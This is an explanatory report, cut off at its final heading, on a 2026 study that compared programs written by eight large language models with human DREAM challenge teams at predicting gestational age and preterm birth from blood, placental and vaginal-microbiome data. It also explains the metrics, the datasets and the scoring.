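# Generative AI and human teams in predicting preterm birth and gestational age: the 2026 UCSF and Wayne State study

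## What the study asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write prose and computer code on request. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, tested whether LLMs can write programs that make medical predictions from molecular data, a job normally done by data scientists. Groups at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Wayne State University in Detroit led the study, which appeared in *Cell Reports Medicine* on 17 February 2026. They gave eight LLMs four tasks, two on the stage of pregnancy and two on preterm birth, and compared the resulting programs with human teams' entries in three earlier competitions that used the same data. Four of the LLMs never produced a program that completed any task. The best AI-written program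 beat the winning human team at estimating the stage of pregnancy from placental tissue. On the other three tasks, the best ones did about as well as the median (middle-ranked) team and scored below the winner.

According to Gadye's UCSF news article, *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, a UCSF master's student and a high school student ran the experiments. The senior scientists already knew the data well, as Marina Sirota of UCSF had co-led one of the three competitions and Adi Tarca of Wayne State had led the other two. The people who organised the human contests therefore also set the LLMs' tasks.

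### Preterm birth

A full pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, and a birth before 37 weeks counts as preterm. The study treats early preterm birth, defined here as delivery before 32 weeks, as a separate outcome.

Sarwal and colleagues say about 11% of babies worldwide are born preterm, which is a little high. They cite the analysis behind the figures that Bradley, Blencowe and colleagues (2025) give in *Born Too Soon*: 13.4 million preterm births in 2020, or 9.9% of all births, with a plausible range of 9.1% to 11.2%. The 11% probably comes from an older estimate of 11.1% for 2010, which appears in *Born Too Soon: The global epidemiology of 15 million preterm births*. The newer estimates put the 2010 rate at 9.8%, so preterm birth did not become rarer between 2010 and 2020.

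Complications of preterm birth are the leading cause of death in children under five, and killed about 900,000 children in 2022. Survivors can have lasting problems with their lungs, heart or neurological development. The danger is greatest for babies born before 32 weeks, who make up about 15% of preterm births.

Preterm birth is hard to predict partly because it has many causes, and a single warning sign would have to cover all of them. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* (2026) explains that infection, inflammation, bleeding, an overstretched uterus and changes in the cervix can all lead to spontaneous early labour. In other cases, doctors deliver the baby early because the mother has pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) or the fetus has stopped growing properly.

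The best-known risk factors also miss most cases. *Assessment of current biomarkers and interventions to identify and treat women* (2024) reports that a woman who has already had a preterm birth, a stillbirth or a late miscarriage may have up to a 32% chance of a preterm birth, but women in a first pregnancy have no such history to assess. Magee, von Dadelszen and Nicolaides (2026), in *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, report that 85% of preterm births happen among the 97% of pregnancies without the strongest risk factors. They add that screening in early pregnancy finds at most 40% of cases if it flags 10% of women. At their preterm rate of roughly 8%, about 80 of every 1,000 women will deliver early. Screening would flag 100 of the 1,000, finding at most 32 of those 80, missing at least 48, and raising a false alarm for at least 68 other women.

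### Gestational age

Gestational age is the length of a pregnancy so far, counted in weeks from the first day of the last menstrual period, about two weeks before conception. Because cycles vary and people may misremember the date, doctors usually correct it with an ultrasound scan. In one public set of maternal blood data, OmicsDI's *Maternal whole blood transcriptomics to assess changes with gestational age*, the researchers subtracted the corrected date of the last period from the date of the blood sample and divided by seven. A sample taken 140 days after that corrected date therefore has a gestational age of 20 weeks.

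Doctors need this number to time tests and treatment, decide when to deliver, and know whether a labour is early. CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, tells obstetric providers in its *Guideline 7 Pregnancy Dating Estimated Date of Delivery* to settle the due date as soon as they have the last period, the first accurate ultrasound, or both. Sarwal and colleagues describe ultrasound as imprecise, with errors that often reach several weeks, but the dating study they cite for this concerns late pregnancy. First-trimester scans are much more accurate.

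The "true" gestational age in these datasets is itself an estimate, so some of a prediction program's apparent error may come from the calendar dates and scans used to make that estimate.

### Three kinds of molecular data

All four tasks start from omics data, which are measurements of thousands of molecules or microbes at once from a single sample. Researchers have been pooling such data for years. *Enabling precision medicine in neonatology, an integrated repository for preterm birth research* describes a public database that the March of Dimes, a US charity for maternal and infant health, set up for this purpose. Some of the bacterial data in the 2026 study came from that database.

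| Task | What the laboratory measured | What the program predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood task (Q1) | Gene activity in the mother's blood | Gestational age | RMSE |
| Placenta task (Q2) | DNA methylation in placental tissue | Gestational age | RMSE |
| Preterm task (Q3A) | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 37 weeks | AUROC |
| Early preterm task (Q3B) | Vaginal bacteria | Birth before 32 weeks | AUROC |

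Nearly every cell carries the same genes but uses only some of them at a time. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so the amount of each RNA in a blood sample shows which genes are active. This pattern changes as pregnancy advances. Tarca, Pataki and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age*, found that the pattern predicts gestational age in both normal and complicated pregnancies.

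In DNA methylation, small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at particular sites without changing the genetic sequence. Haftorn, Jugessur and Bohlin (2026) explain in *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age* that methylation at several sites rises or falls almost in a straight line through pregnancy. A formula that combines enough of these sites works as a clock for gestational age. The purpose of a placental clock is mainly to study how the placenta ages, rather than to date pregnancies. DREAM Challenges, which organised the placenta competition, treats gestational age as a stand-in for the placenta's biological age, hoping to spot placentas that have aged too fast and link them to disease. The target is slightly odd, because a clock that matched the calendar perfectly would leave no gap between biological and calendar age to study.

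The bacterial data list which microbes live in the vagina and each one's share of the total. Bacteria of the genus *Lactobacillus* often dominate. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which diverse communities, and those not dominated by *Lactobacillus*, were more common among women who delivered early. At the finest level of detail, any two people typically share less than half of their microbes, so a table of the data is mostly zeros.

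### Fitting a prediction model and testing it

A prediction model is a formula that takes in measurements and puts out an answer. The simplest kind adds up the measurements, each multiplied by a weight:

predicted weeks = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is one measurement, such as the methylation level at one site, and each b is a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring its predictions close to the known answers for a group of patients called the training set.

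A close fit on those patients is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones. The placenta task offers about 360,000 measurements per sample but only about 2,000 samples to learn from. With that many weights to adjust, many combinations reproduce every training answer exactly, and most of them are useless for a new placenta because they fit accidents of the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting. Researchers therefore score the finished model on a test set, separate data that played no part in the fitting. A common practice is to fit on 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%, but Haftorn and colleagues warn that overfitting can remain a problem when both parts come from the same group of patients. Data from a different hospital or study provide a harder and more reliable test.

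For gestational age, the study scores predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of an error, in weeks. Lower is better. Four invented patients show the calculation:

| Patient | True age (weeks) | Predicted age | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 28 | 31 | +3 | 9 |
| 4 | 36 | 31 | −5 | 25 |

The squared errors add up to 36. Dividing by the four patients gives 9, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 3 weeks. The average error, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 2.5 weeks. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors extra weight, and patient 4 alone accounts for 25 of the 36.

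An RMSE is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the true ages vary. If a program ignored the data and guessed the average, 24 weeks, for all four patients, its RMSE would be 8.9 weeks, so an RMSE of 3 weeks is a large improvement. But if the four true ages were 36, 37, 38 and 39 weeks, guessing the average would give an RMSE of 1.1 weeks, and a program with an RMSE of 3 weeks would be less accurate than that guess. For the same reason, RMSEs from the blood and placenta tasks can't be compared directly.

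Preterm birth is a yes-or-no outcome, so predictions of it need a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The program gives each woman a risk score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who delivered preterm has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

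Take five invented women. Ana and Bea deliver preterm, and their risk scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Carla, Dina and Eva deliver at term, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each preterm case with each term case makes six pairs. Ana outranks all three of the women who went to term. Bea outranks Dina and Eva but not Carla. That is five correct pairs out of six, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

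AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though Ana's predicted risk would fall from 80% to 8%. AUROC also doesn't determine whom to treat. A doctor who acts on scores above 0.5 would flag Ana and Carla, catching one of the two preterm births and raising one false alarm. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 would add Bea and catch both. The curve in AUROC's name plots the trade-off between preterm births caught and false alarms at every possible cut-off.

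### DREAM challenges

Published AUROCs for predicting preterm birth vary widely. *Novel Technologies in Preterm Birth Prediction* (2025) describes a review of 56 studies of risk scores in which AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Differences in patients and measurements account for some of that spread. Another likely reason is that researchers often evaluate their own work, so overfitting can go unnoticed. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* calls this conflict of interest the "self-assessment trap."

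DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) challenges are open scientific competitions meant to avoid the trap. Gustavo Stolovitzky, who also co-wrote the LLM study, founded the organisation with Andrea Califano in 2006, and more than 30,000 people have taken part in its challenges or benefited from them, according to DREAM Challenges' *About DREAM*. The organisers define a question and give teams training data with the answers, but withhold the test answers. Teams build prediction models, which are scored automatically and ranked on a public leaderboard, according to *DREAMTools*, a paper on the scoring software.

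A past challenge is convenient for measuring an AI system. It already has data, a scoring rule and a full ranking of human results, which shows how the top and median teams did.

### What the language models did

The LLMs played an indirect role in the study, and none of them predicted anything about a patient. Someone reading the headline of Gadye's article could easily think that chatbots studied the women's data and worked out who would deliver early.

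The researchers sent each LLM a written request that described the data, where to find them, what to predict, which part was the training set and which the test set, and how to score the result. The LLM replied with a program, usually about a page long, in R or Python, two programming languages common in data analysis. The researchers ran that program on their own computer. It loaded the data, fitted a prediction model on the training set, applied it to the test set, calculated the RMSE or AUROC and drew a plot. Each LLM received one request and gave one answer, which is known as single-shot prompting, so it could not see an error message and try again. The word "model" can mean either the language model that writes the program or the prediction model that the program fits.

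Keeping the two apart makes the results easier to understand. When an LLM failed, typically its program had crashed, for instance because it tried to use a software package that does not exist. When a program ran but predicted badly, the cause could be a poor choice of statistical method, or measurements that held little information about the outcome, which medical knowledge in the LLM could not fix. Sarwal and colleagues also found that programs from two of the successful LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1, gave identical predictions of gestational age from blood.

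## The three competitions that supplied the data and the human scores

Sarwal and colleagues compared the AI-written programs with these human scores:

| Task | Competition held | Score | Top team | Median team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood task | 2019 | RMSE, weeks | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Placenta task | 2024 | RMSE, weeks | 1.24 | 2.5 |
| Preterm task | 2022 | AUROC | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Early preterm task | 2022 | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.58 |

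The median team scored only slightly above 0.5, the score for guessing, on both bacterial tasks, so matching the median on those tasks is much less impressive than matching it on the blood task.

### Blood

Most of the blood data came from one study of pregnant women in Detroit. *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* describes 703 samples from 133 women. Forty-nine had normal pregnancies, 34 went into labour early with their waters intact, 37 delivered early after their waters broke before labour, and 13 had to deliver before 34 weeks because of pre-eclampsia. The organisers added 32 public samples from 16 other normal pregnancies, for a total of 735 samples from 149 pregnancies.

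They divided these at random into 367 training samples and 368 test samples, with two restrictions. They kept all of a woman's samples in the same set, because samples from the same woman resemble each other and a model could do well on one just from having trained on another. They also put all the public samples in the training set, since anyone could look up their answers.

Teams had to predict gestational age from gene activity alone. The organisers hid the women's diagnoses and did not reveal which samples came from the same woman. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions, and only its best set counted. The organisers received 331 submissions from 87 teams, but only 37 teams described their methods fully enough to enter the final ranking.

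Bálint Ármin Pataki and Istvan Csabai of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest won. They started with 6,106 genes and condensed them using principal-component analysis, which replaces measurements that rise and fall together with a smaller number of combined signals. They then used ridge regression to predict gestational age from those signals.

Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared errors on the training set as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so it minimises

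Σ(actual − predicted)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₚ²)

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose two genes carry almost the same signal. Weights of 50 and −49 give nearly the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs add up to 1. But with the first pair, any small difference between the two genes, which is mostly measurement noise, produces a huge swing in the prediction. The squared weights add up to 4,901 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the penalty rules out the first. This is why ridge regression copes well with data that have far more measurements than samples.

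The winning model's predictions had an RMSE of 4.5 weeks and a correlation of 0.83 with the true ages. Given those figures, guessing the average age for every test sample would have produced an RMSE of at most about 8 weeks (4.5 divided by √(1 − 0.83²)). The winning model therefore reduced that error by less than half, and the median team reduced it by at most a third.

On average, the model overestimated gestational age by 3.7 weeks for first-trimester samples and by only 0.6 weeks for second-trimester samples (14 to 28 weeks). It underestimated third-trimester samples by almost 2 weeks. Tarca and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the larger number of second-trimester samples in the training set. Regression also tends to pull predictions toward the middle of the range when the data are only moderately informative, because this keeps the squared errors down.

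Prediction errors were about as large in complicated pregnancies as in normal ones, and complicated pregnancies supplied more than half of the samples. After the competition, the organisers built a much smaller model from 249 genes, many of them involved in immune responses and inflammation. Its RMSE was 5.1 weeks, still better than the median team's.

The researchers also examined how much of the prediction error might come from faulty pregnancy dating. They used the winning method to predict the time left until delivery, which does not depend on a remembered last period or an ultrasound scan. For women who went into labour naturally at term, the RMSE was again 4.5 weeks. The test covered only 64 samples from 11 women, but it suggests that dating mistakes were not the main problem and that gene activity in blood is only a rough guide to the stage of pregnancy.

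The second part of the competition, which Sarwal and colleagues left out of their four tasks, was on predicting preterm birth from blood samples. In samples taken at 27 to 33 weeks, models based on blood proteins had an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting preterm labour with intact membranes, compared with 0.6 for models based on gene activity.

### Placenta

A placenta normally reaches the laboratory after the birth, when doctors already know how long the pregnancy lasted, so researchers are interested in the difference between the age the clock predicts and the true gestational age. A common method, described in *The association of prenatal ambient air pollution with placental epigenetic gestational age*, is to plot predicted age against true age for many placentas, fit a straight line, and measure how far each placenta lies above or below it. If the line gives a predicted age of 37.8 weeks for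 a 38-week placenta, a 38-week placenta with a predicted age of 39 weeks has an "age acceleration" of 1.2 weeks.

The winning team's software page, *Placental Epigenetic Clock to Estimate Aging by DNA Methylation*, lists pre-eclampsia, poor fetal growth, preterm labour and placental abruption (when the placenta separates from the womb too early) among the conditions that such measurements could help researchers understand. *The application of epiphenotyping approaches to DNA methylation array studies* describes another use, which is to fill in gestational ages missing from public datasets.

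Haftorn and colleagues report that clocks made from umbilical cord blood give inaccurate ages for placentas, probably because the placenta has a distinctive methylation pattern. Mayne and colleagues had already published a placental clock in 2017, and Lee and colleagues published another in 2019. DREAM Challenges reports that, on the same independent dataset, the average error was 2.6 weeks for the Mayne clock and 0.96 weeks for the Lee clock, so there was little room to improve on the Lee clock.

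*Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* (Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers gathered methylation data on 1,842 placentas from public sources for the competition and measured another 384 themselves. The new placentas, from normal and complicated pregnancies, formed the test set, whose data the teams could not see. According to the winners' preprint, *rplec* (2025), 930 of the public samples were measured with a chip that reads about 450,000 methylation sites and 912 with a newer one that reads about 850,000. The winners used only sites that both chips measure. They trained on 1,742 of the public placentas and kept the other 100 for validation, an interim check before the final test.

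Their model had an RMSE of 1.24 weeks on the test set, which consisted of 384 new placentas. Its average error was 0.99 weeks, according to *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* (2025), the test data's entry in GEO, a public archive of genomic data. The 2019 clock had an average error of 0.96 weeks, but on different placentas. *rplec* also compares the clocks on preterm placentas from a common dataset, and reports an RMSE of 0.56 weeks for the new model, 1.70 for the 2019 clock and 4.02 for the 2017 one. The common dataset may well include placentas that the winners had trained on, because the new model's RMSE there is less than half its RMSE on the test set.

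Two accounts of the winning model disagree about its method. Sarwal and colleagues say it consisted of random forests (averages of many decision trees) in several stages and also used clinical information, such as which complication a pregnancy had. The organisers had not provided that information, but it was public for the training samples. *rplec* also describes several stages and the use of diagnoses, but it calls the method "elastic regression," presumably meaning elastic-net regression, a close relative of ridge regression.

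In that account, the model first estimates age from methylation using what it learned from normal pregnancies. It then adds a correction learned from pregnancies with conditions that lead to earlier delivery, followed by another that depends on the age estimated so far. It needs 10,433 methylation sites in total.

The winners' account is probably right, at least for the model they released. Another version of the *rplec* abstract describes reducing the model to a simple sum whose results differ from the original's by only about 0.1 weeks, which is easy with a linear model and very hard with a random forest.

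The runners-up used elastic-net regression. *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression* (van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann, 2025) describes their method. They picked the methylation sites that best track gestational age, grouped sites that behave alike, and used each group's median as one measurement. Elastic-net regression penalises both the absolute size of the weights and their squares, which pushes many weights to zero and so discards measurements that add little. One version of their model used 434 sites in 176 groups. The team also tried a Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, but it did worse.

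The Leibniz Institute on Aging, the team's employer, gives the team's accuracy as 1.3 weeks in *FLI Team Achieves Success in International DREAM Challenge on Placental Aging* (2024). If that figure is an RMSE, the top two teams were less than a tenth of a week apart, and the median team's error was about twice theirs. One version of the second-placed team's model had an RMSE of 2.65 weeks in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out part of the training set and test the model on it. The test placentas were probably easier to date than the public ones, which came from many different studies.

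The competition also cast doubt on several earlier studies, which had reported that placentas age too fast in preterm pre-eclampsia. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the older clocks had probably created this effect. If a clock overestimates the age of early placentas, as the blood model did with early samples, most placentas from preterm births will look too old. Pre-eclampsia often forces an early delivery, so its placentas would look too old even if they had aged normally.

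Boys born at term with accelerated placentas tended to be smaller. According to GEO, one clock that the organisers built after the competition linked each extra week of acceleration to a drop of about 10 birthweight percentiles. Among preterm babies, by contrast, those with accelerated placentas were less likely to be small for their gestational age. These findings compare groups, and the winning model's average error is about a week, as large as the acceleration that researchers hope to detect. The suggestion in *rplec* that doctors could use the model to assess individual placentas therefore looks optimistic.

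### Vaginal bacteria

The organisers of the bacterial competition had to merge nine studies that used different laboratory methods. Golob and colleagues report that the resulting training set held 3,578 samples from 1,268 women. Of these women, 851 delivered at term and 417 preterm, including 170 before 32 weeks. A third delivered preterm, about three times the worldwide rate.

The test set combined two unpublished groups of women:

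| Source | Women | Samples | Preterm (before 37 weeks) | Of these, before 32 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne State University | 60 | 159 | 20 | 5 |
| Stanford University | 88 | 172 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 148 | 331 | 60 | 13 |

In the Wayne State group, all the preterm births were spontaneous, and the women who delivered at term had no medical or obstetric complications, so the two sets of women differed more clearly than a doctor's patients would. The training data, however, mixed spontaneous births with ones that doctors had induced for medical reasons, often without recording which was which. Vaginal bacteria may offer few clues to an early delivery that doctors induced because of, say, high blood pressure.

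All nine studies identified bacteria by reading the 16S gene, which all bacteria carry in slightly different versions. But the studies read different stretches of the gene, so two laboratories could get sequences with no overlap from the same microbe. When the organisers first plotted the combined data, the samples clustered by laboratory technique. A model trained on these data could easily learn the differences between studies instead of the biology.

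The organisers solved this with a program called MaLiAmPi. For each short sequence, it finds similar full-length 16S genes in a public database. It builds a family tree from those genes and places the short sequences from all the studies on it. Two different stretches of the same gene should land on or near the same branch, and the program groups neighbouring sequences into "phylotypes" that can be compared across studies.

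Species names would have been a poorer basis for merging the data. In Michigan Medicine's *Preterm birth predicted using new approach for harmonizing diverse microbiome data*, Golob compares them to the word "elephant," which doesn't specify whether the animal is male or female, African or Asian. The tree also let researchers add the test samples later, and over 99% of the sequence data in those samples matched phylotypes from the training set. The merging was still imperfect, and for one study that used an older sequencing method, a standard estimate of bacterial diversity was about ten times higher than expected.

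Teams received the results as several tables of features (measurements for a model to use):

- the share of each phylotype in a sample, at three levels of detail;
- the bacteria by species, genus and family;
- seven measures of diversity within a sample;
- the "community state type," a label for the overall mix of bacteria.

They also had the raw sequence counts and some facts about the women, such as age, race and the week of pregnancy when each sample was taken.

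The week of collection could reveal the outcome. A woman who provides a sample at 34 weeks is still pregnant, so she cannot have delivered before 32. To limit this shortcut, the organisers used only test samples from the first 28 weeks for the early preterm task. They also evaluated the leading models without the week of collection. The AUROC of the preterm task's winner did not change, and that of the early preterm task's winner fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

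Teams submitted complete programs, which the organisers ran on the hidden test data. Each team had up to five attempts and could follow its position on a live leaderboard. Golob and colleagues give inconsistent participation figures. In their abstract they report 318 teams, with 148 submissions for the preterm task and 121 for the early preterm task, but in their main text they report 318 participants, with 136 and 110 submissions respectively.

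Nearly all of the best models used decision trees. A decision tree sorts samples by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain phylotype makes up more than 5% of the bacteria. A single tree overfits easily, so a random forest grows hundreds, each on a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. Boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

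Trees suit these data because most entries in the tables are zero and most phylotypes are irrelevant. A tree can leave out any measurement that doesn't help to separate the women, and it can split them by whether a microbe is present, which works well when most of them don't have it. Golob and colleagues think avoiding overfitting was probably essential to the best models, whether they used trees or other methods that sharply reduced the number of features.

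A team from the University of Wisconsin-Madison won the preterm task with an AUROC of 0.69. It used LightGBM, a boosting program, with 1,991 features per sample. Samples from one of the nine studies had been sequenced far more deeply than the rest, so the team trained one model on all the studies and another on that study alone, and blended the two. For women with several samples, it gave later samples more weight. The runners-up, who averaged three sets of random forests, reached 0.64.

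A much simpler entry won the early preterm task. The Techtmann lab at Michigan Technological University scored 0.87 using a random forest with the software's default settings. The second-placed team selected its features carefully and combined five other methods, but scored 0.84.

The winning model was not ready to use, despite its high AUROC. In the check without the week of collection, it had an AUROC of 0.84 but flagged none of the women who went on to deliver early. It ranked the women well, but all of their scores fell below the cut-off. It was still correct for 91% of the women because so few of them had an early preterm birth.

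After the competition, the organisers averaged the predictions of several teams' models. The best combination, which left out models clearly worse than the winner, raised the AUROC to 0.74 on the preterm task and 0.91 on the early preterm task. Averaging often helps because different models make different mistakes. But the organisers used test set scores to choose which models to include and then scored the combination on the same women, so the improvement is probably somewhat inflated.

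Early preterm births were much easier to predict. Golob and colleagues suggest this may be because infections spreading upwards from the vagina cause more of them. The pattern held for several independent teams, which makes it more credible, but they were all scored on the same 13 early preterm cases. With so few cases, moving just one from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower the model's AUROC by about 0.08.

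In a 2025 correction, Golob and colleagues reported that 12 women appeared in both the training set and the Stanford part of the test set. The samples were different, but this is still a possible case of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches a model during training and inflates its score. The organisers removed the 12 women from the test set, which may be why Sarwal and colleagues give the winners' scores as 0.68 and 0.92, while the original paper gave 0.69 and 0.87. If so, the removal raised the winning score on the early preterm task by 0.05. One would expect removing a leak to lower the score, so the rise suggests that a score based on so few cases is unstable.

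## How the AI systems were prompted, run and scored, and which produced working code

Four of the eight LLMs ran online, on their providers' servers, and four ran on the researchers' own computer. Each of the online LLMs wrote at least some working programs, and none of the local ones did. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* lists the versions:

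| LLM | Developer | Where it ran | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | OpenAI | Online | January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Online | May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Online | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Online | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepSeek | Locally | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | Locally | September 2024 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Locally | December 2024 |
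| Qwen 2.5 Coder | Alibaba | Locally | September 2024 |

o3-mini-high is o3-mini on its "high" setting, which makes it reason for longer before answering. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini as a small, cheap reasoning model that was particularly good at science, maths and coding. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen by "distillation", training an existing, smaller LLM (one of Alibaba's Qwen models) on answers generated by R1.

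The local LLMs ran in LM Studio, a program for running LLMs on one's own machine, on a Windows computer with 192 GB of memory. Sarwal and colleagues take the local LLMs' failure as evidence in favor of larger, cloud-hosted models. Size probably mattered much more than location, since the same LLM would write the same kind of code on any machine. However, an ordinary computer only has room for a fairly small LLM.

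The usual reason to use a weaker local LLM is privacy, because patients' data stay on site. That advantage is smaller in a set-up like this one, where the researchers ran the programs themselves and didn't have to share anyone's measurements even with the online LLMs.

All eight LLMs are now out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks AI models by their results on many benchmarks. o3-mini ranked first of 91 when it came out and now ranks 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o3-mini* page. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* page shows a fall from fourth of 89 to 152nd. The study included some of the best models of early 2025, but their completion rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

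Some of the experiment is also becoming impossible to repeat. OpenAI announced in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that o3-mini-high would leave ChatGPT's menu for paying users in April 2025, three months before the researchers posted their preprint. OpenAI (2026) set GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, four days before the journal published the paper. Developers could still use both models for a while through OpenAI's programming interface, but its *Deprecations* page scheduled o3-mini's shutdown there for 23 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to withdraw the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. DeepSeek-R1 should remain available because DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

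### What the researchers asked for

For the blood task, the researchers specified the data source, the outcome, the number of measurements, the training and test sets, and the scoring measure. They asked for one version of the program in R and another in Python.

The LLM had to decide everything else, including which software packages to use, whether to convert the data into another form, and which statistical method to apply. A program for the blood task had to get through seven steps:

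1. Load the software packages.
2. Download the gene measurements and the sample descriptions from GEO, the public archive.
3. Find each sample's gestational age in the descriptions.
4. Match the descriptions to the measurements, and separate the training samples from the test samples.
5. Fit a prediction model on the training set.
6. Predict the ages of the test samples and calculate the RMSE.
7. Draw the plot.

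A program normally stops at its first error, so its first six steps must all work before it can produce a score. If each had a 90% chance of working, the program would produce a score only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). This makes single-shot prompting a demanding test. Even human programmers rarely write a page of code that runs the first time on an unfamiliar dataset.

In other ways, the researchers made the job easier. Gadye writes that the LLMs built their algorithms "with no human input," but also that the researchers carefully worded the prompts to guide the LLMs to assess the data as the human teams had. People who knew the data well had already chosen the question, the data split and the scoring method. Sirota told Live Science that the data started "in good shape," in tables that an AI could easily read. The data also had no missing values. In many projects, cleaning the data and deciding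 what to ask take longer than writing the code that fits the model.

Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts for the models were very specific and that LLMs would probably do worse at building more complex models. The study therefore tests whether an LLM can turn a precise specification into a working program. It provides little evidence on whether a beginner could have written the specification.

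The researchers left the LLMs' temperature and random seed at their default values. An LLM builds its answer piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from the likely options. The temperature controls how often it picks a less likely option, and the seed is the starting point for the random choices. Sending the same request twice can therefore produce two different programs, only one of which works.

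Eight LLMs, four tasks and two languages make 64 attempts, but the researchers' public archive holds only 48 files of original AI-written code. The researchers describe these as one file for each LLM, competition and language (8 × 3 × 2). The preterm and early preterm tasks came from the same competition, so a single program probably handled both. This fits the results, since every LLM that completed one of these bacterial tasks in a given language also completed the other.

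### Running the programs

The researchers ran all the code on one Linux server with 56 logical processors and 250 GB of memory. Before running it, they installed every package the programs required and disabled any line that tried to install one, so that no program could change the set-up for the others. For the programs that worked, they added lines to save the individual predictions, which they needed for their figures. They made no other changes, even to correct mistakes.

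Installing the packages in advance removed a common source of trouble. Someone repeating this on a laptop might face missing packages, incompatible versions or too little memory for the placenta data. But they could also correct a misspelt name or paste the error message back into the chat, which the study did not allow.

### The scoring rule

Two of the researchers, who between them were experienced in R and Python, reviewed the output of every program and gave it up to five points:

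- 1 point for obtaining the data and putting them in order, including matching the measurements to the sample descriptions;
- 2 points for fitting a model, applying it to the test set and calculating the RMSE or AUROC;
- 1 point for drawing the plot;
- 1 point for accuracy, if the result was within 0.1 weeks (RMSE) or 0.02 (AUROC) of the best model's.

With eight attempts each, an LLM could earn up to 40 points. The winner, o3-mini-high, earned 33:

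| Task | Language | Data | Model | Plot | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Python | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placenta | Python | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Preterm | Python | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Early preterm | Python | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Blood | R | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Placenta | R | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Preterm | R | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Early preterm | R | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
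| All | | 7 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 33 |

On the blood task, o3-mini-high got full marks in R and nothing in Python, although the data and the question were the same.

The other three online LLMs finished well behind it:

| LLM | Blood, Python | Placenta, Python | Preterm, Python | Early preterm, Python | Blood, R | Placenta, R | Preterm, R | Early preterm, R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
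| o3-mini-high | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

The four local LLMs scored zero on everything.

These totals mostly measure whether the code ran. Every attempt in the table earned 0, 4 or 5 points, and every program that finished earned at least 4. Accuracy was worth one point, which went to 18 of the 21 programs that finished a task. It was evidently judged against the best AI-written program, because programs scored five out of five on the preterm task even though the best of them had an AUROC of only 0.57, barely better than guessing.

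Gemini never completed either gestational age task. All 19 of its points come from the bacterial data, which count twice and so raise its total.

The scores also have a few small problems. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced identical predictions on the blood task, but only DeepSeek-R1 received the accuracy point. GPT-4o should presumably have 24 points, which would not change the order. Sarwal and colleagues write that three R programs made predictions but failed to draw a plot, while their scoring table shows five missing plots, two in R and three in Python.

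No program scored between 0 and 4, which is also odd. A program that loaded and matched the data correctly, then crashed while fitting the model, should have earned one point. The researchers mention such crashes, so the reviewers seem to have given no partial credit.

### How many programs worked

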